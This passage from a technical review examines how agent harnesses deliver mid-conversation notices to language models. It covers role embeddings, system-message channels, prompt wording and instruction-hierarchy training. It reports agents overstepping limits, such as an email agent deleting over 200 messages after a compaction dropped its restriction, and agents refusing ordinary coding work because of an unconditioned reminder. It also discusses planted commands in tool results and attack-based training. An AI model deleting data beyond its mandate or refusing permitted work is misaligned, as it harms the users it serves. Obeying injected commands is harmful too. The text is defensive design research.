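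These histories were invented to include misleading remarks, so the rates don't show how often real agents make such mistakes. A memory can also lose a restriction instead of adding a permission. Cerruti and colleagues cite a February 2026 case in which the harness compacted an email agent's context, and the owner's instruction to ask before acting was lost. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had asked it only to review.

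### Marking every token with its role

Role tokens mark only the start and end of a message, so the model has to keep track of the role across the tokens in between. A stronger approach marks the role of every token inside the model.

A language model begins by looking up each token in a table that gives it a vector, called an embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "deploy" gets the same vector whether it comes from the user or from a web page. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second table with one vector for each role: system, user, data and the model's own output. If *x* is the token and *s* its role, the model starts from

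> embedding = T[*x*] + S[*s*]

where T is the usual table and S is the new one. The model learns the role vectors in training. Every token in a user message is shifted by the same amount in the same direction, so each token shows its role even if it is far from the nearest role token. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) keeps this vector and gives each role another learned vector, which a later component uses to take more of the surrounding text into account.

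*ASIDE* (2025) distinguishes only instructions from data. Instructions keep their usual embedding, while data tokens get a rotated one:

> instruction: T[*x*]  data: R · T[*x*]

R is a fixed rotation by 90 degrees. It splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). This preserves the length of the vector and adds no learned parameters.

Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose "deploy" has the embedding (0.4, −0.2), the user vector is (0.1, 0.3) and the data vector is (−0.2, 0.1).

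| Where "deploy" appears | Ordinary model | Added role vector | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.4, −0.2) |
| Web page | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.2, −0.1) | (0.2, 0.4) |

Researchers have tested both methods mainly against attacks. *Instructional Segment Embedding* reports that added role vectors raised average accuracy under attack by up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another. They also improved performance on ordinary instructions by up to 4.1%. *ASIDE* reports that rotation made models much better at separating instructions from data, and more resistant to injected commands, without making them less useful. Neither result shows whether marked tokens would help a model handle a reminder or a job notice.

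It might, because both methods require knowing the role of each token before the model reads it, and a harness can identify exactly which text it wrote. Added role vectors could also help with Dwyer's problem, because they would mark every token of "Please deploy" as the model's own output, no matter how much the phrase sounded like a user.

But neither method has a role for the harness. Adding one to role vectors would only take another row in the table and suitable training. It is harder with rotation, because harness messages don't fit neatly into the categories of instructions and data. A token count is data, but more trustworthy than a web page, while a reminder is an instruction that shouldn't override everything the user has asked for.

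A mark is also useful only if the model learns to act on it. Six of the models Li and colleagues tested marked their own messages internally but couldn't identify them. A developer would therefore have to train the model on harness messages with the new mark, which requires access to the model's weights. Even then, the mark would be wrong whenever the harness mislabeled a message. For example, when Claude Code treated webhook messages as keyboard input, role vectors would have marked them as the user's.

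## Does a separate channel for harness messages help?

Marking every token with its role requires training a model, which most harness developers can't do, so they can only choose among the labels that a provider's interface offers. In 2026 Anthropic added a separate, labelled channel for messages that an operator's software sends mid-conversation. This makes it clearer who sent a message, but it also gives the message the operator's authority. No published experiment seems to compare the same harmless notices with and without such a channel. The case for using one relies on documentation, developers' reports and tests with false or hostile text.

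### The cost of a borrowed label

Before this change, a harness usually sent Claude information partway through a session by putting it in a user message or at the end of a tool result. Claude Code wrapped its reminders in tags, and its system prompt included a note that the tagged text came from the system and was not directly related to the message around it.

The user label attributes a harness notice to the wrong sender. Anthropic explains that Claude treats a user message as coming from the end user and follows the operator's instructions if the two conflict. A reminder under the user label therefore has no priority over the user's own request. The model may also treat the notice as part of the conversation, which could explain why a job notice came back with an invented "Yes, please commit".

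Agents may put too little trust in a notice labeled as a tool result. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises developers not to put their own instructions in tool results, because Claude may ignore them or report them as an attack. In a small hostile test in *Role boundary plasticity*, Claude Opus 5 obeyed a planted command in none of six trials when it came in a tool result and in all six when the same text was a user message. But agents don't always distrust instructions that come with tool results. Claude Code's malware reminder arrived with file contents, and several agents obeyed it even though it stopped them from doing their job.

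Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still recommends the user label for some reminders in very long conversations. That guide covers all current Claude models, including older ones that don't accept the new kind of message.

### The same finding from a tool and from a radiologist

Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, give some idea of how much the presentation of a message can matter. They showed four Claude models up to 20 medical images, each with a yes-or-no question, and had them answer from the image alone. Then they introduced a false finding that contradicted the right answer and asked again. The finding came either from an image-analysis tool that the agent could call or from a user message that quoted it as a radiologist's view. The table includes only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

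| Model | Gave up the correct answer, tool | Gave up the correct answer, radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

All four models usually deferred to the radiologist. Haiku deferred to the tool nearly as often, but Opus almost never did. Opus changed its answer for the radiologist but not for the tool on nine questions, and did the reverse on none. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012 after correction for the four comparisons).

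The pilot can't show whether models give more weight to people than to machines, or to user messages than to tool results, because the source and the channel changed together. The radiologist's view was also an unrequested sentence, while the tool returned structured data on request. Roy and colleagues point out this limitation and propose two further conditions to separate source from channel, one in which a tool retrieves a radiologist's finding and one in which a user message quotes a machine's finding.

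Sonnet 5 appeared more resistant to the tool than it was, because it called the tool for only 8 of its 15 questions. The false finding couldn't have misled it on the other seven. It gave up three of the eight. The study also used only 20 questions instead of the planned 251.

These findings were deliberately false, so the pilot doesn't show how models treat honest notices. But if the channel explains even part of the gap, putting a notice in a user message instead of a tool result would increase both the harm from a mistaken notice and the benefit of a correct one. A developer might miss either effect, because the agents' explanations almost never mentioned that the new finding contradicted their earlier answer.

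### How system messages in mid-conversation work

A conversation in Anthropic's interface is a list of messages. Before Claude Opus 4.8, each message had to come from the user or the assistant, and the system prompt was a separate field before the list. Opus 4.8 and most later models also accept system messages inside the list. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) dates this new channel to May 28, 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.8.

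Such a message must come directly after a user message, and only a message from the model can follow it. Tool results count as user messages because Anthropic's interface sends them under the user label. A system message can also follow the result of a tool that runs on Anthropic's own servers. It can't open the conversation or come between a tool call and its result. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* lists the same rules for Amazon's version of the service, which rejects any request that breaks them. A new notice is therefore always among the last things the model reads before it acts.

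When instructions conflict, a later system message overrides an earlier one, including the system prompt, and any system message overrides the user. If the system prompt tells an agent to run every test after each edit, and a later system message tells it to run only the quick ones, the agent should run only the quick ones from then on, even if the user would prefer the full set. However, Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, whatever their label. A message that tells the model to ignore the user therefore works less well than one that reports what has changed.

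Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record two later additions. One, available since September 1, lets a harness mark a system message as lasting for one turn. The message then stays in the context only until the next user message, which usually means for a single step, because tool results count as user messages. If a harness adds a 100-token reminder after each of 40 rounds of tool calls, the context ends up with one copy (100 tokens) instead of 40 (4,000 tokens).

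This suits reminders like those of Luo and colleagues, most of which applied to only one step. It is less suitable for lasting facts, because a notice that the test server is offline would disappear after one step even if the server were down all afternoon. The harness must also keep sending the expired copies exactly as they were. If it rebuilds them with the current time or token count, it changes the history, and on recent models this invalidates the reasoning that the model wrote after those copies.

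Since July 24, a system message can also withdraw a tool or offer it again, and since September 22 it can define a new one. The harness can therefore keep the cache intact by leaving the original tool list unchanged, and it can hold back some tools until the agent needs them. Without this, a filter that shows only the tool for the next step, like the one Suresh Babu and Iyer proposed, would lose the cache at every step.

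### A short message list

The following list is an invented example that uses the invoice bug again. It shows the conversation just before the harness calls the model for the third time.

| No. | Role | Content | Does the model see it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user | Invoices with a discount show the wrong total. Please fix this. | yes |
| 2 | assistant | Tool call: run(all tests) | yes |
| 3 | user | Tool result: 61 tests passed, 2 failed. | yes |
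| 4 | system, one turn | Request all the files you need at once. | no |
| 5 | assistant | Tool calls: read_file(invoice.py), read_file(discount.py) | yes |
| 6 | user | Tool results: the contents of both files | yes |
| 7 | system | The test server is offline. (Withdraws the tool "run") | yes |
| 8 | system, one turn | Request all the files you need at once. | yes |

Message 4 disappeared when message 6 arrived, although the user had typed nothing. Message 7 has no time limit, so it will stay in the model's context, and the harness will have to send another system message when the server is back. Messages 7 and 8 can follow each other because the interface treats adjacent system messages as one group, which comes after tool results and before the model's next output.

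Each notice is now a separate message under a label that neither the user nor the tools use, unlike in the first version of this session.

Now suppose the user types "Also update the changelog" while the agent is reading the files. For most models, Anthropic suggests passing this on as another system message, with an introduction explaining that the user sent it while the agent was working. The agent can then add the request to its current job instead of stopping that job to handle it. This is a slightly odd use of the channel because it puts the user's words under the operator's label, so only the introduction shows who wrote them.

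### When a model ignores an honest notice

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in autumn 2026, are exceptions. Anthropic trained them to resist commands hidden in tool results, and as a side effect they may treat a system message that comes right after a tool result as untrusted text and ignore it. In the example, they could miss the changelog request.

For these two models, the harness should add the user's words to message 6, as a separate text block after the tool results. Reminders and other notices still go in their own system message after that. A notice and the user's words should never share a block, because the model could then tell them apart only by their wording. It might answer the notice as if the user had written it, or dismiss the user's request along with the notice.

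This protects the user's request but not always the notice, because when the user has typed nothing, the notice still comes directly after a tool result, where these models may ignore it. Anthropic seems to accept this, perhaps because missing a reminder usually matters less than missing a request.

In principle, a model could follow every genuine notice and ignore every fake one by relying only on the role token. An attacker can write "system message" on a web page but can't insert the real token, provided the software treats the page as ordinary text. But Ye and colleagues' probes suggest that models also use style and position to identify who is speaking, and a genuine notice after a tool result appears in the same place as an attacker's command would. Training a model to trust text in that position less will probably make it miss more genuine notices too.

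How much this matters depends on how often harness notices and planted commands appear. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tool results, the harness adds a notice after 5,000 of them, and attackers have planted commands in five. If the agent ignores 2% of the notices, it misses 100 of them to resist at most five attacks. That may still be worthwhile, because one successful attack could leak a customer database, while most of the missed notices would be minor. It would not be worthwhile if one of the 100 was a notice that the user had withdrawn permission to deploy.

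Anthropic doesn't give a rate for ignored notices, and there seems to be no published measurement of such false alarms for any model. The medical-imaging pilot has an indirect figure for distrust of tool results. Opus 5 gave the same answer to 16 of 18 questions whether the tool offered the correct finding or the false one. It was right on 12 of the 18 with the false finding, so it was right on at most 14 with the correct one and wrong on at least four. Ignoring a tool clearly leads to errors when the tool is right, though Opus 5 may not have called the tool for all four questions, and a medical finding is not a harness notice.

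A fairly simple direct test would be to send the same honest notice after a tool result and after an ordinary user message, and count how often the model acts on it in each place. Repeating the test with a matched set of planted commands would show whether the model also resists more attacks in the place where it ignores more honest notices.

### OpenAI's roles and channels

OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, use a format called Harmony. It has five roles, which OpenAI ranks in this order for resolving conflicts between instructions: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The system message holds background facts, such as the current date and the reasoning setting in a sample from OpenAI's software package. The developer message holds the operator's instructions and tool definitions. Harmony therefore separates facts about the session from the operator's rules, at least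 at the start of a conversation.

It still has no role for the harness, so the same reminder could rank first or last depending on the label the harness developer gives it.

Harmony also uses the word "channel", but its channels label the model's output. Text in the "final" channel is for the user, "analysis" holds the model's reasoning, and "commentary" usually holds calls to the developer's tools. The harness can use these labels to decide what to display and what to run, but they don't help the model distinguish a job notice from a user's request.

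OpenAI's hosted service has used developer messages in place of system messages since the o1 models. OpenAI's interface documentation describes developer messages as instructions the model should follow "regardless of messages sent by the user". They are part of what OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the chain of command, a framework for deciding which instructions apply. Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a model should obey developers and users except in certain categories of harmful request.

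A harness can use the developer label for its notices, with much the same effect as Anthropic's system messages. Codex uses it for file permissions but not for the working directory. This seems sensible, because only the permissions have to hold even if the user asks for something else.

### What happened when Claude Code used the new role

Claude Code began sending system messages inside conversations on the day Opus 4.8 came out, and its changelog did not mention the change. This broke software that imitated Anthropic's interface or relayed requests made through it. vLLM, an open-source server that people use to run Claude Code with other models, accepted only user and assistant messages in the list, so it rejected the new system messages. A forum post, *Claude Code >= 2.1.154 breaks with vLLM Anthropic-compatible endpoint on DGX Spark*, advised people to stay on the previous version. yalindogusahin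 (2026), in *fix(llm/messages): normalize Claude Code in-conversation system messages*, describes the same failure in agentgateway, which passes requests from applications to models.

A developer who wrote a repair for vLLM tried three ways of handling the new messages. Syraxius, in *[Bugfix][Anthropic] Normalize Claude Code system messages*, reports the results:

| Treatment of the system messages | Result |
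|---|---|
| Leave them in place | The models' chat templates rejected them. After changes to the templates, the models behaved badly. |
| Turn them into tagged user messages | The models behaved worst. They discussed the notices as if Syraxius had written them. |
| Move them into the system prompt at the top | Syraxius did a full day of coding without problems. |

This is the closest thing to a comparison of channels for harmless notices, but it is one developer's impression of a few unnamed models, with no counts and no fixed set of tasks. It supports the worry about the user label, and adding tags did little to help. Leaving the notices under their own label also worked badly, probably because developers had never trained these models on system messages in the middle of a conversation. A separate role may help only if the model has learned what it means.

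A commenter on the same page added that a chat template might drop a message with the new role, or print it as user text, without alerting the developer. Other templates leave no room for a separate notice. *Problem with Gemma3 and vLLM* explains that Gemma 3 and some Mistral models require user and assistant messages to alternate strictly.

Moving every notice to the top avoids these problems but can be expensive. On July 4, LiteLLM, a company whose gateway connects applications to many models, released a version that did this. Wang and colleagues, who work there, found that Claude Code sent a new system message about every three turns, and each one now changed the start of the prompt. For the customers who reported the problem, the share of input read from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. A token the provider has to store again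 costs at least 12.5 times as much as one it reads from the cache. The answers were still correct, so nobody at LiteLLM noticed until a customer complained on July 8. The company released a corrected version two days later.

The original customer wanted the change because Claude Code was sending the new role to older models that reject it. Claude Code checks the model's name for a version number. If a company has renamed the model to something without one, like "bedrock-claude", Claude Code treats it as supporting the newest features. LiteLLM's corrected version moves the notices only for models that can't accept them in place.

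Moving a notice also removes information about when it arrived. In the example, the model would read at the top of the context that the test server was offline, and then see a test run that had worked. It couldn't tell whether the server failed after that run or came back before it.

### A bad notice with the operator's authority

Anthropic's new channel is for operator messages, and the harness uses it too. A token count, a malware reminder and a company's privacy rule all arrive under the same label, so the label shows that a message came from the operator or the harness, but not how much weight it deserves.

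A separate channel could make a badly written notice more harmful. When the malware reminder came with the contents of a file, a model had some reason to set it aside. As a system message, its ban on improving the code would override the user's request to fix a bug. It would also override the system prompt, because later system messages take precedence over earlier ones. Claude resists instructions that work against the user, which might prevent some refusals, but nobody seems to have tested this.

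Anthropic's *Build an orchestration mode* shows how much a short notice can authorize. In its example program, an agent has a tool that splits a job among many subagents, and it may normally use the tool only when the user asks. Once a system message announces that the mode is on, the agent has standing consent to use the tool for every substantial task. One call can start up to 200 subtasks, whose results a second group of agents checks. A one-line reminder follows about every ten user messages. The notice that ends the mode goes out only with the user's next message, so switching the mode off while the agent is working does not withdraw consent for the current request.

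The same authority makes corrections more effective. Milco's system prompt wrongly told Claude Code that the user was not watching. With the new channel, the harness could send a notice whenever the user returned to the keyboard, and the model should then follow the notice over the outdated paragraph. If the notice were labeled as a user message, it would have less authority than the system prompt it was meant to correct.

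Developers also have to watch for outside text in their own notices. A notice that a background job has failed is safe to send as a system message, but the job's error output may contain text from a web page. The harness can report the failure in the system message and leave the output in a tool result. Even a notice that a file has changed usually includes the file's name, which anyone could have chosen in a shared project.

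## Which wording, placement and formatting reduce unwanted effects?

Developers commonly recommend wrapping harness text in labelled tags, stating facts instead of giving commands, saying when an instruction applies, avoiding repetition, and putting each notice close to the decision it concerns. Researchers have tested only some of these practices on harmless text, and each can backfire.

Older models were very sensitive to such details. *@skills* (2026) cites findings that the choice and order of examples in a prompt could move a model's score from near the best known to near chance. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) cites work from 2023 and 2024 in which models made poor use of information in the middle of long contexts and reasoned worse when the context contained irrelevant text. Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed.

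### Labelled tags

Labelled tags are short, matching markers placed before and after a piece of text to identify what kind of text it is. They should help a model recognize where a harness message begins and ends, especially when the message directly follows the contents of a file. Even meaningless tags seem to help somewhat, since a pair of them helped Qwen2.5-72B reject false statements in Chen and colleagues' test.

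In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) compared a written label with a real role. They gave 14 open models conflicting harmless instructions, such as different naming styles for the same data fields, and a program checked which one each model followed. Across almost 1.9 million replies, they changed only how the instructions were delivered, not their wording.

One test gave models an operator's instruction, under a line identifying it as the operator's policy, and then a later message that contradicted it. The instruction was either in the system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) or in an ordinary user message. When the task was to choose a tool or a place to write a file, every model followed the instruction more often when it was in the user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Both versions had the label, so we can't tell how much it contributed.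 The result doesn't justify sending harness notices as user messages, because an agent may then mistake a job notice for the user's reply.

The choice of marker may matter too. *LatentMD* (2026) tested whether models could write Python text blocks that contained triple quotation marks, which also open and close such blocks. The largest models produced valid code in 32 to 68% of cases, depending on the condition. Every model always produced valid JSON, whose opening and closing brackets differ. Reading marked text may be easier than writing it, but it takes little effort to give a notice different opening and closing tags that don't occur in the surrounding text.

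Tagging a notice doesn't always stop a model from mistaking it for the user's words. The models that Syraxius tried still made this mistake, and the model in the Cursor case copied the tags into its own output. A tag also doesn't prove who wrote a message, because anyone who can put text in front of the agent can type one.

Laddha and colleagues also tried a more explicit label, a priority number on each instruction, and told the model that lower numbers take precedence. Qwen3.5-9B followed this rule 91% of the time when it reasoned first and 73% of the time when it didn't. No model reached 95%, even with only two priority levels, so a harness shouldn't rely on priority numbers for anything that must not fail.

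A harness message that asks for a reply in a certain format can also affect the reply's content. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports that open models reasoned and wrote substantially worse when the prompt asked for JSON, XML, LaTeX or Markdown. Most of the loss came from the request itself, not from software that enforces the format. Letting the model answer freely and reformat the answer afterward recovered most of the loss. Most recent closed models lost little or nothing. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave less varied answers after a single added clause such as "Reply with JSON only". No similar study seems to compare formats for the harness's own notices, such as XML tags and Markdown headings.

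### Position matters more when instructions conflict

Laddha and colleagues found that models were more likely to follow the first of two conflicting instructions when both were in the same message than when each had its own. Of the replies that followed either instruction, 72 to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, compared with 23 to 63% when they were in separate messages.

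If a harness adds a notice to the end of a user message or tool result, and the notice contradicts something earlier in the same message, these models will probably follow the earlier text. A developer who wants a notice to replace an old instruction should therefore send it as a separate message, though the model may still follow the old instruction. When two messages conflicted, the Qwen 3 models usually followed the later one, while the gpt-oss models followed each about equally often.

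Models also almost never mention such conflicts, so developers have to check their own messages for them. By the researchers' keyword count, at most 2.9% of replies flagged the contradiction or hedged.

When instructions don't compete, position seems to matter much less. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gave models lists of up to ten instructions and found no consistent link between an instruction's place in the list and whether the model followed it. McMillan also found no detectable effect of a rule's position in an instruction file. With 50 sessions per condition, that study had a 99% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, though a further analysis didn't positively support the absence of one. In *The Compliance Gap*, an instruction's content explained about four times as much of the variation in compliance as its position did.

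The content of the rules may also explain why a contradictory rule made no difference in McMillan's sessions. Both rules were explicit, but the file described the required comment as part of an internal audit system, while the only reason given for banning such comments was to keep the code clean and readable. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 tends to do better when given the reason for a request, but McMillan didn't test the requirement without its justification.

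The main reason to put a notice near the decision it concerns is that the agent has had no time to neglect it. The formatting experiment described earlier gives some support for this, since a reminder helped most when the original instruction was far from the end of the response. But a notice that arrives while the agent is busy with something else may distract it, as the elapsed-time notices may have done in Brilliantov and colleagues' competitions. The harness therefore needs an observable sign that the decision is coming, such as a request to run a deletion command, rather than an arbitrary time such as the halfway point of a 24-hour session.

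### Conditions and facts

The malware reminder is the obvious argument for stating when an instruction applies, since an "if" could have prevented many of the refusals. Some experimental evidence also suggests that models act on conditions. In Devoto and colleagues' study, most models waited to compact until about the point the prompt suggested, and two of them compacted far earlier without that instruction. However, the researchers removed the whole instruction, not just the threshold.

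That condition was easy to check because the model could see how full its context was. A model could much more easily misjudge a condition like "if this change is risky". Narrow wording doesn't always prevent unwanted effects, either. In Liang and colleagues' tests, even fairly narrow notes about a user's permission often led to unsafe actions.

Sometimes the harness, rather than the model, should check whether a reminder applies. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests a reminder that contains statements Milco found in Claude Code's prompt, including that the user is not watching and that the agent should proceed without asking when an action is reversible. Anthropic recommends it for "autonomous pipelines", where nobody is there to answer, but the reminder doesn't state this condition, so the model can't know when the reminder doesn't apply. Adding "if the user is away" would hardly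 help, because the model usually can't tell whether the user is away.

Anthropic advises that a notice should report what has changed instead of overriding the user with a command, but it gives no measurements to support this. The closest comparison is Nabi and colleagues' budget experiment, in which a plain statement of the budget did about as well as versions that added a warning or an instruction to plan. That experiment used one small model, and its commands did not oppose the user.

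Facts can also have unwanted effects. Anthropic suggests reporting the number of tokens left, but warns in its guide for Fable 5 that the model occasionally trims its work or suggests a new session in very long conversations, most often when the harness shows a token countdown. Anthropic advises developers to leave the count out if they can. Otherwise, they can add that the model has "ample context remaining" and should continue. This reassurance becomes false if the harness still sends it when only 3,000 tokens are left.

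### Saying it once, and the shorter Claude Code prompt

Repeating a rule uses tokens, and the copies can end up different if developers edit one and forget the other. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, published in July 2026, drops earlier advice to repeat important instructions. It reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic says it made the cut mainly because some instructions conflicted with others and models followed the examples in the prompt too closely.

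Trimming had begun earlier on a smaller scale. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared versions from around the release of Sonnet 4.5 and found that the prompt had shrunk from 188 lines to 169. Some of the removed lines had been quick fixes for how older models behaved, and training had apparently made those fixes unnecessary.

An outside check in Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* broadly supports the size of the later cut. It captured the prompt that Claude Code sends to each model. The Opus prompt had fallen from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on (69% shorter) and to 514 with it off (81% shorter).

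The claim about quality is harder to assess because it comes from a developer reporting on its own product. Coding evaluations may miss changes in refusals, unnecessary questions or how well the agent explains itself. Anthropic's tests had also missed the harm from its 25-word limit for several weeks. Even if quality stayed the same, some of the deleted lines may have helped while others did harm. The result is good evidence that the old prompt was much longer than it needed to be for coding, but it doesn't show which lines were unnecessary.

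It is also weak evidence against repetition, because many other things changed too. In *The Compliance Gap*, compliance was 65% when an instruction appeared repeatedly and 26% when it appeared only in a tool description. Compliance was higher when the instruction appeared in the system prompt or a user message than in a tool description, so repetition gained less than 39 points over the best single place. Still, giving an instruction only once is a poor choice if it appears in a tool description.

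Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports from an interview with the Claude Code team that lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of the latest models' work. But *Prompting Claude Fable 5* offers a paragraph against unrequested changes in which four sentences begin with "Don't". The difference may be that this paragraph addresses one known problem, while a long list may cover problems that never occur. Anthropic elsewhere recommends starting with a minimal prompt, which can still be fairly long, and adding instructions for failures that appear in testing.

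### Rewriting a reminder

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to delete old log files, and the harness adds a reminder after every command. The reminder is meant only to protect one folder of customer records, but the first version below would also forbid the agent from deleting the logs and its own temporary files.

| Version | Wording | When the harness sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Deletion is permanent. You must not delete any files. | After every command |
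| With a condition | Do not delete files in customer_data unless the user has approved it. | After every command |
| As a fact | The folder customer_data has no backup, and the user has not approved any deletions there. | After every command |
| With a limited duration | The same as above | For one turn, when a command involves that folder and both statements are true |

Adding the condition lets the agent delete the logs. This step has the most support, though the support is indirect. Agents have refused ordinary work because of an instruction with no condition, and models in Devoto and colleagues' study mostly followed a stated threshold.

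The advice to replace the command with a fact is based on practice. The fact gives the agent a reason to be careful, which could help in cases the developer didn't foresee, such as overwriting the records instead of deleting them. But it leaves more to the model's judgment, and a model that prioritizes finishing the task might delete the files anyway. A cautious developer could keep the condition and add the fact as the reason for it.

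The duration limit prevents the notice from going out of date. If the user approves a deletion and the old notice stays in the context, the agent will read contradictory statements. Luo and colleagues had good results with reminders that mostly lasted for a single step, but they didn't compare them with permanent versions of the same text, so it is still an assumption that limiting the duration improves the agent's decisions.

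A developer could test all four versions on a mix of tasks, some where the agent should delete files and some where it should ask first. The test should count needless refusals and wrongful deletions, and include an irrelevant sentence for comparison, since any added sentence can change the results. For records that really have no backup, though, the harness should block the deletion until the user approves it, because that is more reliable than any wording.

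### Why a convention may fail on the next model

Models differ in how they resolve the same conflict. In Laddha and colleagues' tests without reasoning, when an operator's instruction conflicted with a later one, Qwen3-8B followed the earlier instruction only 7% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 42% of the time. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank instructions by role, followed the earlier instruction in most of the cases where they acted. A developer who tuned a harness on gpt-oss might therefore wrongly conclude that Qwen would also reliably follow a rule placed at the top of the context.

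The same change in placement can have opposite effects on different models. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) tested one instruction in either the first or second turn of conversations in which the user questioned the model's answer. With the instruction in the first turn rather than the second, one small model gave up its answer 14 percentage points more often and another gave it up 8 points less often. The 14-point increase could be due to chance (p = 0.085).

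Many instructions were written to correct a model's habit, and they can do harm when a new model doesn't have that habit. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* gives the example of "hold all findings for the final response", which developers wrote for models that wrote too much while working. Fable 5.1 already writes few updates, so this instruction can leave users without one for minutes. Anthropic advises removing such instructions before adding new ones.

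Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared published copies of two system prompts for Anthropic's chat product. The Fable 5 prompt warned at length against too many headings and bullet points. The Fable 5.1 prompt dropped most of this warning and allowed lists where they make an answer clearer. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 lists too little structure in chat replies as a problem.

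A badly written instruction can also do more harm when the model follows instructions more closely. Anthropic lists literal instruction following among the traits that set Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 apart. An older model might have ignored the second sentence of the invented reminder and deleted the logs, while a more literal one would refuse. Anthropic tells developers to retest any technique that its general guide ties to a particular model before using it on another.

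Wording hardly changes some behaviors. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop it from thinking first at medium effort or above. For easy requests, Anthropic recommends lowering the effort setting instead.

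## Does training on interleaved message streams help?

Training can sometimes change behavior that no wording will, but it requires access to the model's weights. Training on "interleaved message streams" usually means training on one long sequence in which messages from the user, tools and other sources alternate. It can also mean a newer method in which each source has its own stream and the model reads one token from every stream at each step. Both methods have made models more resistant to planted commands, but there is little evidence on whether either helps with harmless harness messages.

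Most agents already learn from alternating messages. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes training examples in which reasoning alternates with actions and observations. Whether this training helps therefore depends on which messages the examples contain and which responses the training rewards.

### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model whose instructions to follow when instructions conflict. They ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output. OpenAI later added developer messages between system and user messages.

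Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule exactly. Each instruction allows some set of replies, C. The model starts with all possible replies, B₀, and goes through the instructions from the highest rank to the lowest:

> Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply remains; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the system message requires valid JSON, the user wants the word "kiwi" in the reply, and a tool result contains an instruction to write plain prose. A reply that follows the first two instructions must be JSON, not plain prose, so the model ignores the instruction in the tool result.

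Under this rule, Claude Code's malware reminder would stop an agent from fixing a bug if the reminder came in a system message, but not if it came in a tool result. A token count contains no instruction, so every reply is compatible with it, and the rule doesn't specify whether an agent should stop early after reading one.

Guo and colleagues built their training examples in two stages. Before training, a language model wrote tasks, each with a high-ranking instruction, a blank for a lower-ranking message, and a short program to check the reply. For example, if the instruction requires the word "kiwi", the program looks for that word. The researchers kept only the programs that distinguished good sample replies from bad ones, then reviewed the tasks by hand.

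During training, a second model fills in the blank with an attack. It tries a message on the current version of the target model and revises the message based on whether the reply passes the check, up to a fixed number of attempts. The target model then answers the final message several times and earns a reward for each reply that passes. The tasks are easy, so a failure usually means the model followed the wrong message.

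A model could earn many of these rewards by refusing whenever a password comes up. To prevent this, the researchers added tasks in which the attacker makes a harmless request look forbidden and a refusal counts as a failure. In one, the high-ranking message contains a password and the sentence "It is not confidential."

The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of resistance from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score rose from 84% to 95% when system and user messages conflicted, but stayed at 86% when system and developer messages conflicted. The model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against the older model o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

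Most of these tests contain attacks. The refusal tests are more relevant to harness messages, because they contain harmless text that resembles an attack. The score on these tests rose from 0.79 to 1.00 for tasks like those in the training set, but barely changed for tasks from another source, going from 0.91 to 0.90. The model learned to accept the kind of harmless request it was trained on, but showed no sign of accepting other kinds more often. It might therefore need training on harmless harness messages too.

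### Harmless text in the training data

A model that sees unexpected text mainly in attacks may learn to distrust all such text, and some Claude models seem to ignore honest notices for a similar reason. Several research groups therefore mix harmless examples into the training data. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), the system and user prompts conflict in half of the pairs and agree in the other half. *HIPO* (2026) uses the same ratio to keep the model from becoming too cautious.

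*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats tool output similarly, training models on pairs of better and worse replies. Of the pairs with no attack in the tool data, 70% include harmless tool data, so that the model does not associate tool data itself with an attack.

This is the right kind of precaution for harness notices, but the share of conflicts may need to be much smaller. Honest notices probably far outnumber planted commands, so a model trained with conflicts in half of its examples could still treat too many honest notices as planted commands.

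The kind of conflict in the training data also matters. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide a task into goals and constraints. They found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals, such as a system message that asks for a translation and a user who asks for a poem. Adding such conflicts made two open models better at following the hierarchy on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

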